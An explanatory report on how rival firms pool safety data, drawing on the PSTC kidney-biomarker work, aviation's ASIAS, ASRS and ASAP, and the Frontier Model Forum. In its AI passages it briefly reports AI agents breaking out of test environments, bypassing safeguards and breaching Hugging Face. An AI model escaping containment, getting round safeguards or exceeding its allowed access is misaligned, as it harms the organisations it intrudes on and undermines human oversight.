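# Sharing Safety Data Among Rival Firms: Pharmaceuticals, Aviation and Frontier AI

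## What safety data sharing among rivals is and why firms do it

Safety data sharing among rivals means that competing companies pool records of what went wrong, or nearly did, while keeping their products, prices and plans to themselves. Drug companies share laboratory tests that warn of organ damage. Airlines share flight data and employees' accounts of errors. Since 2025, six large AI companies have exchanged some findings about weaknesses in their models and threats to them. A trusted third party that competes with none of the contributors often holds or analyses the pooled material.

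People in the drug industry call this kind of work "pre-competitive". In *Pre-Competition*, the law professors Contreras and Vertinsky (2016) looked for an agreed meaning of the word and found none. One definition they collected is "competitors sharing early stages of research that benefit all". Another depends on whether the data gives a firm an edge over its peers. The second is more useful because rivals also share data at late stages. Airlines share data from passenger flights, and one drug consortium that Contreras and Vertinsky describe looks for genetic markers of bad reactions to medicines already on sale. In the second sense, work or data is pre-competitive when rivals share it because none of them expects to win customers by holding it alone.

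Safety data means records of harms, hazards, tests for hazards and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). Capability information, by contrast, is information a rival could use to judge how advanced a firm's product or research is, or to match it. A record of a hard landing is nearly pure safety data because it reveals almost nothing about an airline's fares or route plans. A record that a compound damaged rats' kidneys is also safety data, but if it includes the compound's structure, competitors can learn what the firm is working on. A finding that an AI model can help someone build a weapon both identifies a hazard and measures the model's ability.

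### Three exchanges

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC), founded in March 2006, is part of the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formed to help drug companies cooperate. According to C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, companies had developed newer ways to test a drug's safety, but regulators did not accept them as proof of safety because the methods differed from firm to firm and had not been independently validated. Under the plan in the FDA's founding announcement, carried by Drug Discovery Online (2006), members would share their tests, and C-Path's outside experts and the other members would check them.

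Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) is the US airlines' pool of safety data. According to its own history, it started in October 2007 with seven airlines and now has agreements with more than 220 aircraft operators. Two of its main sources are the data recorded on every flight, which airlines analyse under Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA), and employees' reports of errors under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, counted over 31 million flight records and 500,000 safety reports in a report to Congress. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, acts as the trusted third party. Before analysts use the data, the programme de-identifies it by removing details that would show which crew or airline a record came from.

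The AI companies share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The agreement, described in the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, allows them to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Only members take part. Two months earlier, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) had drawn lessons for the FMF from voluntary safety bodies in aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*.

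### The arithmetic of rare events

Serious hazards are rare, and a firm that studies only its own records may never meet them. Let p be the chance that a hazard shows up on any one flight, and n the number of flights. The chance that it stays hidden through all n flights is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a hazard occurs on average once in 100,000 flights, an airline that flies 50,000 times a year has a 39% chance of encountering it in a given year. In most years, then, the airline learns nothing about the hazard from its own flights. It would need more than nine years to raise that chance to 99%. Ten airlines of that size could do so in one year by pooling their records.

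A single sighting is also weak evidence. One odd event looks like bad luck, and analysts will usually want several before they call it a pattern. The gap between going alone and pooling is much wider on that standard:

| | Flights a year | Average sightings a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One airline | 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Nine airlines pooled | 450,000 | 4.5 | 98.9% | 83% |
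| Ten airlines pooled | 500,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 88% |

Pooling shares existing observations but produces no new ones. Together, the ten airlines would meet the hazard about five times a year with or without a pool. Without one, on average four airlines would meet it, most of them only once, and the other six would not know it existed.

The calculation makes two assumptions that real data only partly satisfy. The first is that the hazard is equally likely on every airline's flights. A confusing approach to one airport affects only the airlines that fly there, though the pooled data can still warn others if they ever open the route. The second is that every occurrence is recorded. Flight recorders capture a steep descent automatically, but a crew's misreading of a chart enters the pool only if the crew reports it.

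Real accidents are even rarer than the hazard in the example. Avionews reports 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights worldwide for 2025, or one in about 760,000. At that rate, the airline with 50,000 flights a year would average one accident every fifteen years, and all ten airlines together would have a roughly even chance of a year without one. Members of a pool that held only accident records would learn very slowly, which is a good reason to collect near misses and routine flight data as well.

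Some people working on AI security agree. In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations around the chipmaker NVIDIA proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for incidents and near misses. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs expected near misses to be the most valuable part, because breaches make headlines while an AI agent that probes a boundary and fails leaves no public trace (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

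*Safety Data Sharing*, a guide from the US business-aviation association NBAA, points out that many small operators do not generate enough data to understand their own risks, which gives them a simple reason to pool their data. Drug companies have a similar problem with data on compounds. According to *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology*, a group of industry scientists realised in 2008 that their firms together held the largest collection of unpublished, high-quality animal toxicity data. Each firm had kept its share confidential, so nobody could use the whole collection to predict which new compounds would be toxic.

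### When contributing pays

A firm that joins a pool gets warnings of hazards it has not yet met. It may also get a benchmark. ASIAS lets an airline compare its operations with a de-identified industry norm that it could not work out from its own data. Firms in the drug consortium join to get a test that the regulator will accept.

Firms also have reasons not to share. According to PharmTech's *Co-Opetition in Drug Development*, drug companies may hesitate to share insights that could help competitors reach the market faster, and those with strong product pipelines may be less willing to work with those whose pipelines are thin. A candid record of a failure can also interest a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer. Collecting and cleaning the data also costs money.

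In words, contributing pays when the extra benefit a firm gets *by contributing* exceeds the cost of exposing its data plus the cost of preparing them:

V(in) − V(out) > E + C

V(in) is what the pool is worth to a firm that contributes, and V(out) is what it is worth to that firm if it withholds its data while the others keep sharing theirs. E is the expected loss from exposure to rivals, regulators or courts, and C is the cost of preparing the data.

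The subtraction on the left is where the trouble lies, because a firm can value a pool very highly and still have little reason to add to it. Suppose one of the ten airlines withholds its records but still hears the findings. The pool shrinks to nine airlines, and the chance of spotting the hazard in a year falls from 99.3% to 98.9%. That is all the silent airline gives up on this measure, and in return it exposes nothing. If all ten reason the same way, there is no pool and each is back at 39%. This is free riding, and it does not require anyone to be especially cynical. (On the stricter standard of three sightings the loss is about five percentage points, so the temptation weakens when analysts need a lot of data.)

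An obvious remedy is to give findings only to contributors, which lowers V(out). The Frontier Model Forum's limit on membership works this way, and so do benchmarks reserved for participants. But the most important safety findings are the hardest to withhold from free riders. In 2014 the FAA used ASIAS data to warn operators about taking off with the wing flaps retracted, and nobody would want a crew to miss that warning because its employer had not signed up.

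Drug consortia have run into the problem with money as well as data. At a National Academies workshop, one speaker asked what new members should receive and what should happen if their support does not match that of the others. In 2014 ten companies joined the US National Institutes of Health in a $230 million search for new drug targets. The project studied diseases rather than drug safety, but the incentives are similar. Fortune reported that the organisers had planned to include schizophrenia but dropped the disease when fewer than four companies would pay for the work.

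The inequality looks least favorable for the largest firms. An airline with a million flights a year would meet the example hazard about ten times on its own, so it needs the pool least, and it also has the most records to expose. Yet by 2020 every major US airline had joined ASIAS, probably partly because one firm's accident can hurt the whole industry. In 1996, the crashes of ValuJet flight 592 and TWA flight 800 killed 340 people. Early the next year a White House commission directed the FAA to cut the fatal accident rate to a fifth of its level within a decade, and that order affected every carrier, including those that had not crashed. The government and industry group that took up the work decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety. Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* suggests that readers will struggle to recall an airline advertising itself as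 safer than another.

Fear of a rival's accident does not by itself stop free riding, though, because it belongs on the left side of the inequality only to the extent that a firm's *own* data make that accident less likely. The effect is close to nil for a small operator but may be substantial for a large airline, whose records make up much of the pool. This would help explain why the big carriers take part.

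AI companies share a reputation in much the same way. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards had damaged trust in AI. The committee was concerned with AI in general, so a developer's record of well-behaved agents would do little to protect it from that loss of trust.

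### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing" and "incident reporting" as if they meant the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May of that year, separates them and adds a third term:

- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange in which the parties both give and receive, so as to learn before anything goes badly wrong. It is usually voluntary and depends on trust. Governments can take part.
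- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. It runs in one direction, and the duty to report usually comes from law.
- **Incident response** is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time, mostly by the affected firm's own staff.

AI developers can follow incident reporting rules without sharing what they learned with other developers. In 2026, for example, AI agents belonging to OpenAI breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, describes what followed. California officials said that the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require developers to routinely share lessons from incidents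 with one another.

The two briefs disagree about near misses. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing, arguing that broad legal duties obscure important signals and make firms wary of speaking freely. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, with a trial of legal protection for firms that report early and candidly. The Forum's preference is unsurprising, since its members would carry the new duty, but the worry about candour is real, and GovAI concedes this by proposing the protection. Aviation suggests that voluntary and mandatory reporting can work together. ASIAS combines employees' voluntary reports with occurrence reports that air traffic services must file.

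The labels in current proposals do not reliably show whether a scheme involves reporting or sharing. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called for an international "incident-reporting" pilot modelled on aviation. Countries would exchange information with one another, including on near misses that trigger no legal duty, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). In the Forum's terms, that is mostly sharing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a body that would set standards for reporting safety incidents (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Those standards would not by themselves give the three companies' rivals anything to learn from.

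### What an exchange has to do

Whoever builds an exchange has to make contributing worthwhile for each firm and then make the pooled data useful. That comes down to six tasks:

1. Draw the line between safety data and capability information, so that firms know what they are giving away.
2. Protect the employees and firms that report, so that candour does not cost them a job or a fine.
3. Agree on formats and definitions, so that analysts can recognise the same hazard in ten firms' records.
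4. Pool the data without exposing who contributed what.
5. Act on the findings, since a pattern that changes nobody's practice prevents no accidents.
6. Stay within competition law. Rivals who meet to discuss safety can also use the meeting to shut others out, and outsiders will suspect them of it. The chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere has already accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

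## Deciding what to share and what to keep private

Organ damage eliminates at least a third of the compounds that enter drug development, according to Nature Biotechnology's *Reaching consensus on biomarker use*. A firm that spots the damage early can drop a compound before spending much on it, so drug companies had good reason to invent their own tests. The standard tests detect damage late. For more than a century, doctors and toxicologists have checked kidneys by measuring serum creatinine and blood urea nitrogen (BUN), two waste products that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. But kidneys have spare capacity, so the levels may stay normal until the organ has lost much of its function.

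In an animal study, a pathologist can make up for this by examining the kidney under a microscope. *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (Sauer, Walker and Porter, 2015) points out that such an examination is rarely possible in a human trial. Without a good early test, developers may harm volunteers or abandon a safe drug. They need a safety biomarker, a measurable substance in blood or urine that signals damage to an organ.

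### Why a private test was not enough

A company could use its own test to choose among compounds, but regulators gave the test little weight without independent validation. According to an earlier paper with the same title as the review by Sauer and colleagues, *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, proving a test's worth requires data on many compounds, at a cost that one company could not easily cover. Many different companies also held intellectual property in the candidate markers.

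The proof leads to qualification, a regulator's formal decision that drug developers may rely on a biomarker for a stated use. Sauer and colleagues compare the stated use to the label on a medicine. A marker qualified for rats is not automatically qualified for people, but any developer can cite it in an application for the stated use without proving again that it works.

PSTC started with eight drug companies, including Merck, Novartis, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. Drug Discovery Online reported that the companies would check one another's tests and C-Path would summarise those checks for the FDA, which advised the consortium but did not join. When the first results came out, C-Path counted more than 200 scientists from sixteen companies, non-profit organisations and the regulators.

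### What the members put in

The consortium began with markers of kidney damage, and Merck and Novartis did most of the work. Their researchers identified and tested new markers, then passed their findings to the other members for further study, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. The FDA's assessment, *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009), records that the consortium considered 22 markers and sought qualification for seven. The consortium did not have enough data for many of the others.

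The two companies gave the regulators detailed data, including readings for individual rats, images of tissue slides and reports on how well each test performed in the laboratory. They could do this without exposing their pipelines because toxicologists already knew that most of the compounds they chose were harmful. Novartis dosed its rats with the antibiotics gentamicin and vancomycin, the cancer drugs cisplatin and doxorubicin, the transplant drug tacrolimus and three other kidney toxicants. A rival could learn nothing about what Novartis planned to sell from data showing that cisplatin damages rat kidneys. Using known toxicants also made the experiments better, since the scientists knew in advance which organ each compound was likely to damage.

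The FDA's review identifies one of Merck's compounds only as "carbapenem A", which reveals that it belongs to the carbapenem family of antibiotics but not which molecule it is. PSTC members later did something similar when they tested markers of damage to the pancreas. C-Path names more than ten of the toxicants in those studies and lists the rest as "proprietary drug candidates". This masking works because a regulator judging a marker mainly needs to know whether the marker rose when the tissue was damaged. But nobody outside the firm can repeat an experiment on an unnamed compound.

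The members also had to settle who would own the results. Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* reported a compromise in which a company could patent a testing method developed in the collaboration but had to give the other members access. The guarantee covered only members, and terms that favour members are one reason such groups need advice on competition law.

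### Checking one firm's test in another's laboratory

Under the founding plan, companies would test one another's methods. In the kidney submission, this happened for only one new marker, kidney injury molecule-1 (KIM-1), a protein that injured kidney cells produce and shed into the urine. Merck, Novartis and an FDA laboratory all measured it. Novartis alone supplied the rat data for clusterin, cystatin C, β2-microglobulin and total protein, and Merck alone supplied the data for albumin and trefoil factor-3.

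Regulators accepted six of the seven markers even though only one firm had tried each of them, which complicates the story that they would refuse such tests. In those cases, the consortium added a common method. Merck and Novartis described tissue damage in an agreed vocabulary, graded it on the same scale, and compared every new marker with creatinine and BUN. Scientists from other companies could also challenge the claims before the regulators saw them.

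The evidence for KIM-1 was stronger. In *Kidney Injury Molecule-1 Outperforms Traditional Biomarkers of Kidney Injury*, Vaidya, Ozer and colleagues (2010) compared the alarm thresholds that the two companies' data produced, setting each so that 95% of uninjured rats fell below it. The KIM-1 threshold was 1.87 times the normal level in Novartis's studies and 1.89 times in Merck's, although the companies used different strains of rat and different study designs. The thresholds for NAG, an older urine marker, differed more, at 1.4 and 2.4 times the normal level. But the threshold depends mainly on how much healthy animals vary, so the KIM-1 match is better evidence that the two laboratories' results agreed for healthy rats than for injured ones.

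The FDA's reviewers wanted a stricter check because nobody had split the same urine samples and tested the portions at both sites. The two versions of the test also shared an origin: Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston ran the KIM-1 measurements for Merck, and Novartis's contractor used antibodies from Joseph Bonventre, one of the Brigham scientists. The contractor interpreted the readings with proprietary software, and the reviewers could not tell how it had been validated. A study can be convincing even if the company hides a compound's identity, but hiding part of how a test works weakens the case for the test.

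The reviewers also objected that the pathologists who read the tissue slides had known which rats received which dose. Each marker was judged by whether it agreed with the pathologist's reading. Someone who expects damage in the high-dose group may see more of it there, which would make the marker look better than it is. The FDA suggested that Merck and Novartis read each other's slides. The consortium instead sent 256 slides to a pathologist at SRI International, a research institute. SRI was a founding partner of C-Path and a member of the consortium, so the pathologist was independent of the two companies but not entirely of the project. The consortium also insisted on identifying some of the slides from undosed rats, so the second reading was not fully blind.

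### How well the markers worked

Toxicologists score a marker by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the marker reads higher in a randomly chosen injured rat than in a randomly chosen uninjured one. A perfect marker scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. A second measure is how many injured rats the marker detects when its threshold is set so that only 5% of uninjured rats exceed it.

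Vaidya and colleagues drew on seventeen rat studies, ten from Novartis, six from Merck and one in which researchers briefly cut off the blood supply to the kidneys. The results for damage to the kidney's tubules were:

| | KIM-1 | BUN | Serum creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, Novartis | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| AUC, Merck | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Injured rats caught, Novartis | 79% | 52% | 44% |
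| Injured rats caught, Merck | 99% | 71% | 68% |
| Mildest injuries caught, Novartis | 71% | 48% | 29% |
| Mildest injuries caught, Merck | 99% | 45% | 20% |

KIM-1 had its largest advantage in detecting mild injuries, which the old tests usually missed and developers most need to catch. Merck's figures for mild injury come from only 20 injured rats, so the 99% deserves some caution. KIM-1 also gave fewer false alarms when other organs were injured. When Novartis dosed rats with two liver poisons, KIM-1 stayed at normal levels, while creatinine rose with one of them even though the kidneys were unharmed. KIM-1 did less well with the diuretic furosemide, missing mild damage in 14 animals. Furosemide injures a lower stretch of the tubule, where KIM-1 may detect damage less reliably.

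The consortium and the regulators disagreed about which rats to count. The figures in the table leave out rats that were given a kidney poison but whose kidneys looked normal under the microscope. The consortium argued that a raised marker in such a rat might be an early sign of damage, or might come from an injury elsewhere in the kidneys, since the pathologist had examined only one section of one kidney. The FDA's reviewers replied that nobody had shown this, and they counted every such reading as a false alarm.

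The regulators had the stronger argument, because a study that assumes the marker is right whenever it disagrees with the microscope assumes much of what it was supposed to prove. But the dispute had little effect on the study's conclusion. On the stricter count, KIM-1 scored 0.88 in Novartis's studies, against 0.75 for BUN and 0.72 for creatinine, and it still scored above 0.96 in Merck's. The choice of count matters more to anyone who uses the test, because the stricter count roughly doubles the alarm threshold, to 3.9 times normal.

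Other markers were better at detecting damage to the glomeruli, the kidney's filters. The European Medicines Agency's *Final conclusions on the pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS experience* (2009) gives AUCs of 0.90 for cystatin C and 0.89 for β2-microglobulin, against 0.74 for BUN and 0.55 for creatinine, which is barely better than chance. Trefoil factor-3 was the only one of the seven markers that did not beat either standard test, but it qualified because it added information to them.

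### From rats to human trials

The consortium sent its first kidney data to the American and European regulators in June 2007 and made eight more submissions by November, many answering reviewers' questions. The European agency's medicines committee adopted its conclusions in April 2008. In June, Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA, EMA to Consider Additional Drug Safety Test Results* (2008) reported both agencies' decision and noted that this was the first time a group of drug companies had jointly proposed safety tests to them. Japan's regulator followed in 2010.

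The agencies approved the seven markers for voluntary use, alongside the standard tests, to detect sudden drug-induced kidney damage in rats. They did not qualify the markers for general monitoring of patients, because the data did not show clearly how the readings tracked an injury as it worsened or healed. A company that wanted to use them in an early human trial would need the regulator's agreement in each case.

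Extending the work to people took another decade. PSTC had little clinical expertise, so in 2011 it partnered with a biomarkers consortium run by the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. They measured the markers in healthy volunteers and in patients taking cisplatin, a drug known to affect the kidneys. In October 2018 the FDA qualified a single score that combines six urine markers, including KIM-1. BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018) described this as the first such decision for a safety marker in human trials. The permitted use is again narrow. Developers may apply the score to healthy volunteers in first-stage trials when they already suspect that a drug harms the kidneys. The score is valid for a group of volunteers on the same dose, but not for an individual.

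PSTC's liver marker, glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH), followed a similar course. The standard blood tests for liver damage measure enzymes that muscle also contains, so they are hard to interpret in patients with muscle diseases such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy. GLDH comes mainly from the liver. The consortium first asked to use GLDH in healthy people and patients at every stage of drug trials, but the FDA doubted that it could distinguish drug damage from existing liver disease. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), a letter dated 12 November, allows GLDH only in trial participants whose standard liver readings are high because of muscle injury, and only alongside the standard tests. One of the lead researchers told C-Path (2025) that the work had taken more than ten years from the first study.

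The main steps took very different lengths of time:

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Founding of PSTC to first kidney submission | March 2006 to June 2007 | 15 months |
| Review of the seven rat markers | June 2007 to April 2008 | 10 months |
| Rat decision to the six-marker score for human trials | April 2008 to October 2018 | 10½ years |
| FDA review of the plan for GLDH | November 2019 to May 2020 | 6 months |
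| Plan review to full GLDH submission | May 2020 to December 2023 | 3½ years |
| FDA review of the full GLDH submission | December 2023 to November 2025 | 23 months |

Human studies account for much of the delay, but the regulators also raised their standards after the first decision. Sauer and colleagues describe a bottleneck that formed as the agencies worked out what evidence to require. In 2014 the agencies introduced a smaller reward, the letter of support, to encourage companies to study a promising marker before it qualifies, and PSTC received the first one.

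It is hard to judge how widely companies use the qualified markers, because their use is voluntary and C-Path does not say how many trials have used them. It cites published reviews, as well as talks in which scientists from AstraZeneca and Merck described better detection of kidney injury. Staff from both companies co-wrote *Renal biomarker qualification submission* (Dieterle, Sistare and Goodsaid, 2010), the consortium and regulators' joint account of the 2008 decision, so neither company is a disinterested source.

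By 2026, PSTC's members had shared data from more than 90 animal studies and more than ten clinical ones. The consortium's next candidate is another urine panel for kidney damage, meant for people with normal kidney function. The FDA accepted the plan in December 2024, after 26 months, and has invited a full submission. Markers for muscle and pancreas damage are at earlier stages. The FDA and its parent department supply 56% of C-Path's funding, so the regulator helps to pay for the organisation whose evidence it judges.

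### Separating tools from products

The kidney work suggests a rule for deciding what rivals can share. A measuring tool is a good candidate when it reveals little about the product it measures and when every firm needs the regulator to accept it. KIM-1 meets both conditions. A company can publish everything about how to measure the protein without disclosing a single compound in its pipeline, and a reading that the FDA does not trust is of limited use to any of them. (An AI company's test for dangerous abilities meets the first condition less easily, because the score also shows what the model can do.)

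The first condition reduces what a firm loses by sharing, but not to zero. A firm with a better private test could weed out toxic compounds sooner than its rivals, and it gives up that lead when it shares the test. Under the second condition, the firm gains enough from sharing to make up for this loss.

Qualification is a strange reward for contributing, though, because firms that contributed nothing can use a qualified marker too. V(out) in the earlier inequality is therefore high, and free riding ought to be a serious problem. It was less of one for Merck and Novartis because a regulator's decision is all or nothing. When one airline in ten withholds its records, the other nine still find nearly every hazard. But if Merck or Novartis had withheld its kidney studies, the markers that it alone had tested would have had no rat data behind them, and the decision the firm wanted would never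 have come. Members also had guaranteed access to any patents. A company has much less reason to contribute if it has only a few ordinary studies to offer, or if its marker has already qualified.

### What the companies kept back

The rule fits fairly well with what companies have refused to share. Sauer and colleagues report that new markers were slow to win acceptance partly because companies that used them would not release the results. The companies had willingly shared the tool but withheld readings from their own drugs, which is the same division the rule makes.

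They gave two reasons, but the rule accounts for only the first, competitive advantage. The second was caution about legal liability for unsafe drugs, which remains a worry even if rivals can learn nothing. Suppose a firm shares a record in which an unnamed drug raised KIM-1 in several volunteers. Competitors may be unable to identify the drug, but if it later harms patients, a plaintiff's lawyer who traces the record will ask why the firm carried on. A tool can therefore meet both conditions while firms withhold the evidence needed to improve it, so the rule needs a further condition, that sharing must not add much to the contributor's legal risk.

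Companies have also shared things that would be private under the rule. Fortune reported in 2014 that eight large firms had given researchers 58 abandoned compounds to test against other diseases. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, recalled people telling him five years earlier that companies would never agree to this. A compound is a product, but an abandoned one reveals much less about a firm's plans. The European project eTOX, which pooled old animal-study reports, also relied on material that had lost some of its commercial value. So the line between tool and product can change over time, and a firm that refuses to share a result this year may be willing to release it after the drug has failed.

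The joint search for drug targets that Collins organised is a harder case, because its members agreed to pool data and even some patented molecules with no regulator's approval at stake. Collins said they did so because no single company seemed able to profit enough from the leads alone. A shared scientific obstacle, like a regulator's acceptance, can therefore make sharing worthwhile. Companies shared their most valuable products less freely. Merck let Pfizer, Amgen and Incyte work with its new cancer drug through business partnerships that might mean splitting the revenue, rather than through a pool.

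Sauer and colleagues proposed that companies share the withheld readings through a neutral third party, which would hold anonymised results from many companies' trials, recorded to a common standard. C-Path now runs such a collection, the Biomarker Data Repository. The December issue of C-Path's *BmDR Quarterly Newsletter* (2025) announced a series of workshops to encourage contributions, which suggests that companies still do not offer these data readily.

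## Protecting the people and firms that report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet flew into a mountain in Virginia while descending toward Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, a controller cleared the flight for its approach 44 miles from the airport, and the crew took this to mean that they could descend to 1,800 feet, although the safe minimum there was 3,400 feet. The captain noticed the higher figure on the chart during the descent, but the crew discussed it and decided that it did not apply because the controller had already cleared them.

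Six weeks before TWA Flight 514 flew into Mount Weather, Virginia, on 1 December 1974, a United Airlines crew made the same mistake there at night and discovered it only after landing. They reported it to their company's new reporting programme, and United warned all its pilots. According to *ASRS*, NASA's account of the national system that followed, United had no way to pass the warning to other airlines. The accident investigators, quoted in US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, called the coincidence ironic and noted that United's programme was anonymous.

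The crash is usually blamed on a failure to share safety reports, but the investigators also found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terms and had not resolved the confusion. A shared report would at least have reached TWA's pilots without the FAA having to act.

### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

The FAA opened its own reporting scheme in April 1975, and most aviation organisations opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near midair collisions. People who had supplied data for that study believed that the FAA had kept the results from them and had manipulated or omitted some of the data. Another objection was that pilots would be reporting their errors to the agency that can fine them and suspend their certificates.

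The FAA already had evidence of how much this fear mattered. From 1968 to 1971, it gave immunity to airlines that reported near misses, and it learned of an average of 1,620 a year. In 1972, after the immunity expired, it learned of 231. McKenzie and Shughart (1987) cite these figures in *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* to show how heavily near-miss counts depend on the reporting rules. If near misses were about as common in 1972 as before, the FAA was missing about six in every seven that it would have learned of under immunity.

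The FAA then asked NASA to run the scheme. NASA does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots. The new version protected firms as well as people from the start. Before the aviation organisations would recommend it to their members, they secured agreement that the database would not name airlines or give an aircraft's make or model.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and issued 130 bulletins about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. By 1979 it was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year; its designers had expected 2,000. The FAA still pays for most of the work, but NASA funds the director's post to keep the system independent, as NASA (2017) explained in a briefing.

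### How a report to NASA protects its author

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can file a report on paper or online. Each form has an identification strip with the reporter's identifying details.

NASA's staff first check each report for crimes and accidents. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. These reports keep the names, so the system does not protect people who report crimes or accidents. For any other report, an analyst may contact the author with questions. NASA then time-stamps the identification strip, returns it to the author and keeps no copy. It also deletes any other details that could identify the people involved. After that,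 NASA cannot name the author. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA who wrote a report, and says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

The returned strip has a second use. The FAA may learn of the same error from somebody else, such as a controller, and it can then investigate and formally find a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

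- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove having reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

The stamped strip, which serves as proof of filing, is the only document that links a name to a report. The person who filed the report keeps the strip and will produce it only if it helps them.

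Confidentiality and the waiver encourage reports of different errors. With the waiver, filing with NASA is worth roughly the chance that somebody else will report the error multiplied by the harm a suspension would do to the pilot. That value is high for an error a controller watched on radar and close to zero for one nobody saw. Confidentiality makes it safe to report an unseen error, but the pilot has to want to help. The waiver therefore gives pilots the strongest reason to report when the FAA is most likely to hear about the event anyway, which is a drawback in a system meant to uncover unknown hazards.

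Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, made a related complaint to Congress in 1979, saying that the FAA already knew of most of the problems reported to NASA. Under the original rules, a single timely report protected everyone involved in an incident. Bond wanted to end this "blanket immunity" while keeping reports confidential. By Bond's figures, the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and the waiver had prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule.

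The aviation organisations admitted that some pilots abused the waiver but thought the reports were well worth it. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, examined the blocked cases. According to Eisenbraun, he found that in about 28% of them the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45 days allowed whether a report existed. Burton blamed another 40% on faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures, so the FAA itself caused most of the damage to enforcement.

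They compromised, and the waiver now covers only people who file a report themselves, can prove they did, and have no recent violation. Reports kept rising, to 32,000 a year by 1997 according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). NASA processed its 500,000th report in 2001 and had received more than 558,000 about a year later. Boldmethod, a pilot-training site, now puts the total at over 1.5 million. These figures show that pilots will report in large numbers under a limited waiver, but they cannot show that pilots would report without one, because air traffic grew over the same decades and Bond's full plan never took effect.

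### Settling an error inside the airline

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) sends reports to people who can retrain a pilot or rewrite an airline's manual, whereas NASA can only spot patterns. ASAP began as a test with pilots at a single airline, and the FAA issued the first general rules in January 1997, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. By January 2009, 73 airlines had joined.

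The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) sets out the current rules. An employee sends a report to the airline's ASAP manager, who passes it to an event review committee made up of one member from the airline's management, one from the union and one FAA inspector. All three must agree on whether to accept the report and what should be done about it, though each only has to find the decision acceptable, not think it the best one. The members' bosses are not supposed to interfere.

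Under an important exception to the unanimity rule, the FAA's member decides alone whether to accept a report of an apparent violation if the committee cannot agree, so the union has no veto. Since 2018, however, the law does favour the employee initially, because the committee must presume that a report qualifies unless it finds a reason to exclude it.

Reasons for exclusion include intentional or reckless violations and anything involving crime, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol or deliberate falsification. The committee may also exclude an employee who keeps making the same error after earlier corrective action. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA takes no action against the employee, even if the agency already knew about the event. The employee must complete any corrective action the committee asks for, usually training, or lose the protection.

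The airline may not use an accepted report to discipline anyone. It may still discipline an employee based on information it obtained independently, and this clause has caused most of the problems.

### Data that nobody chose to report

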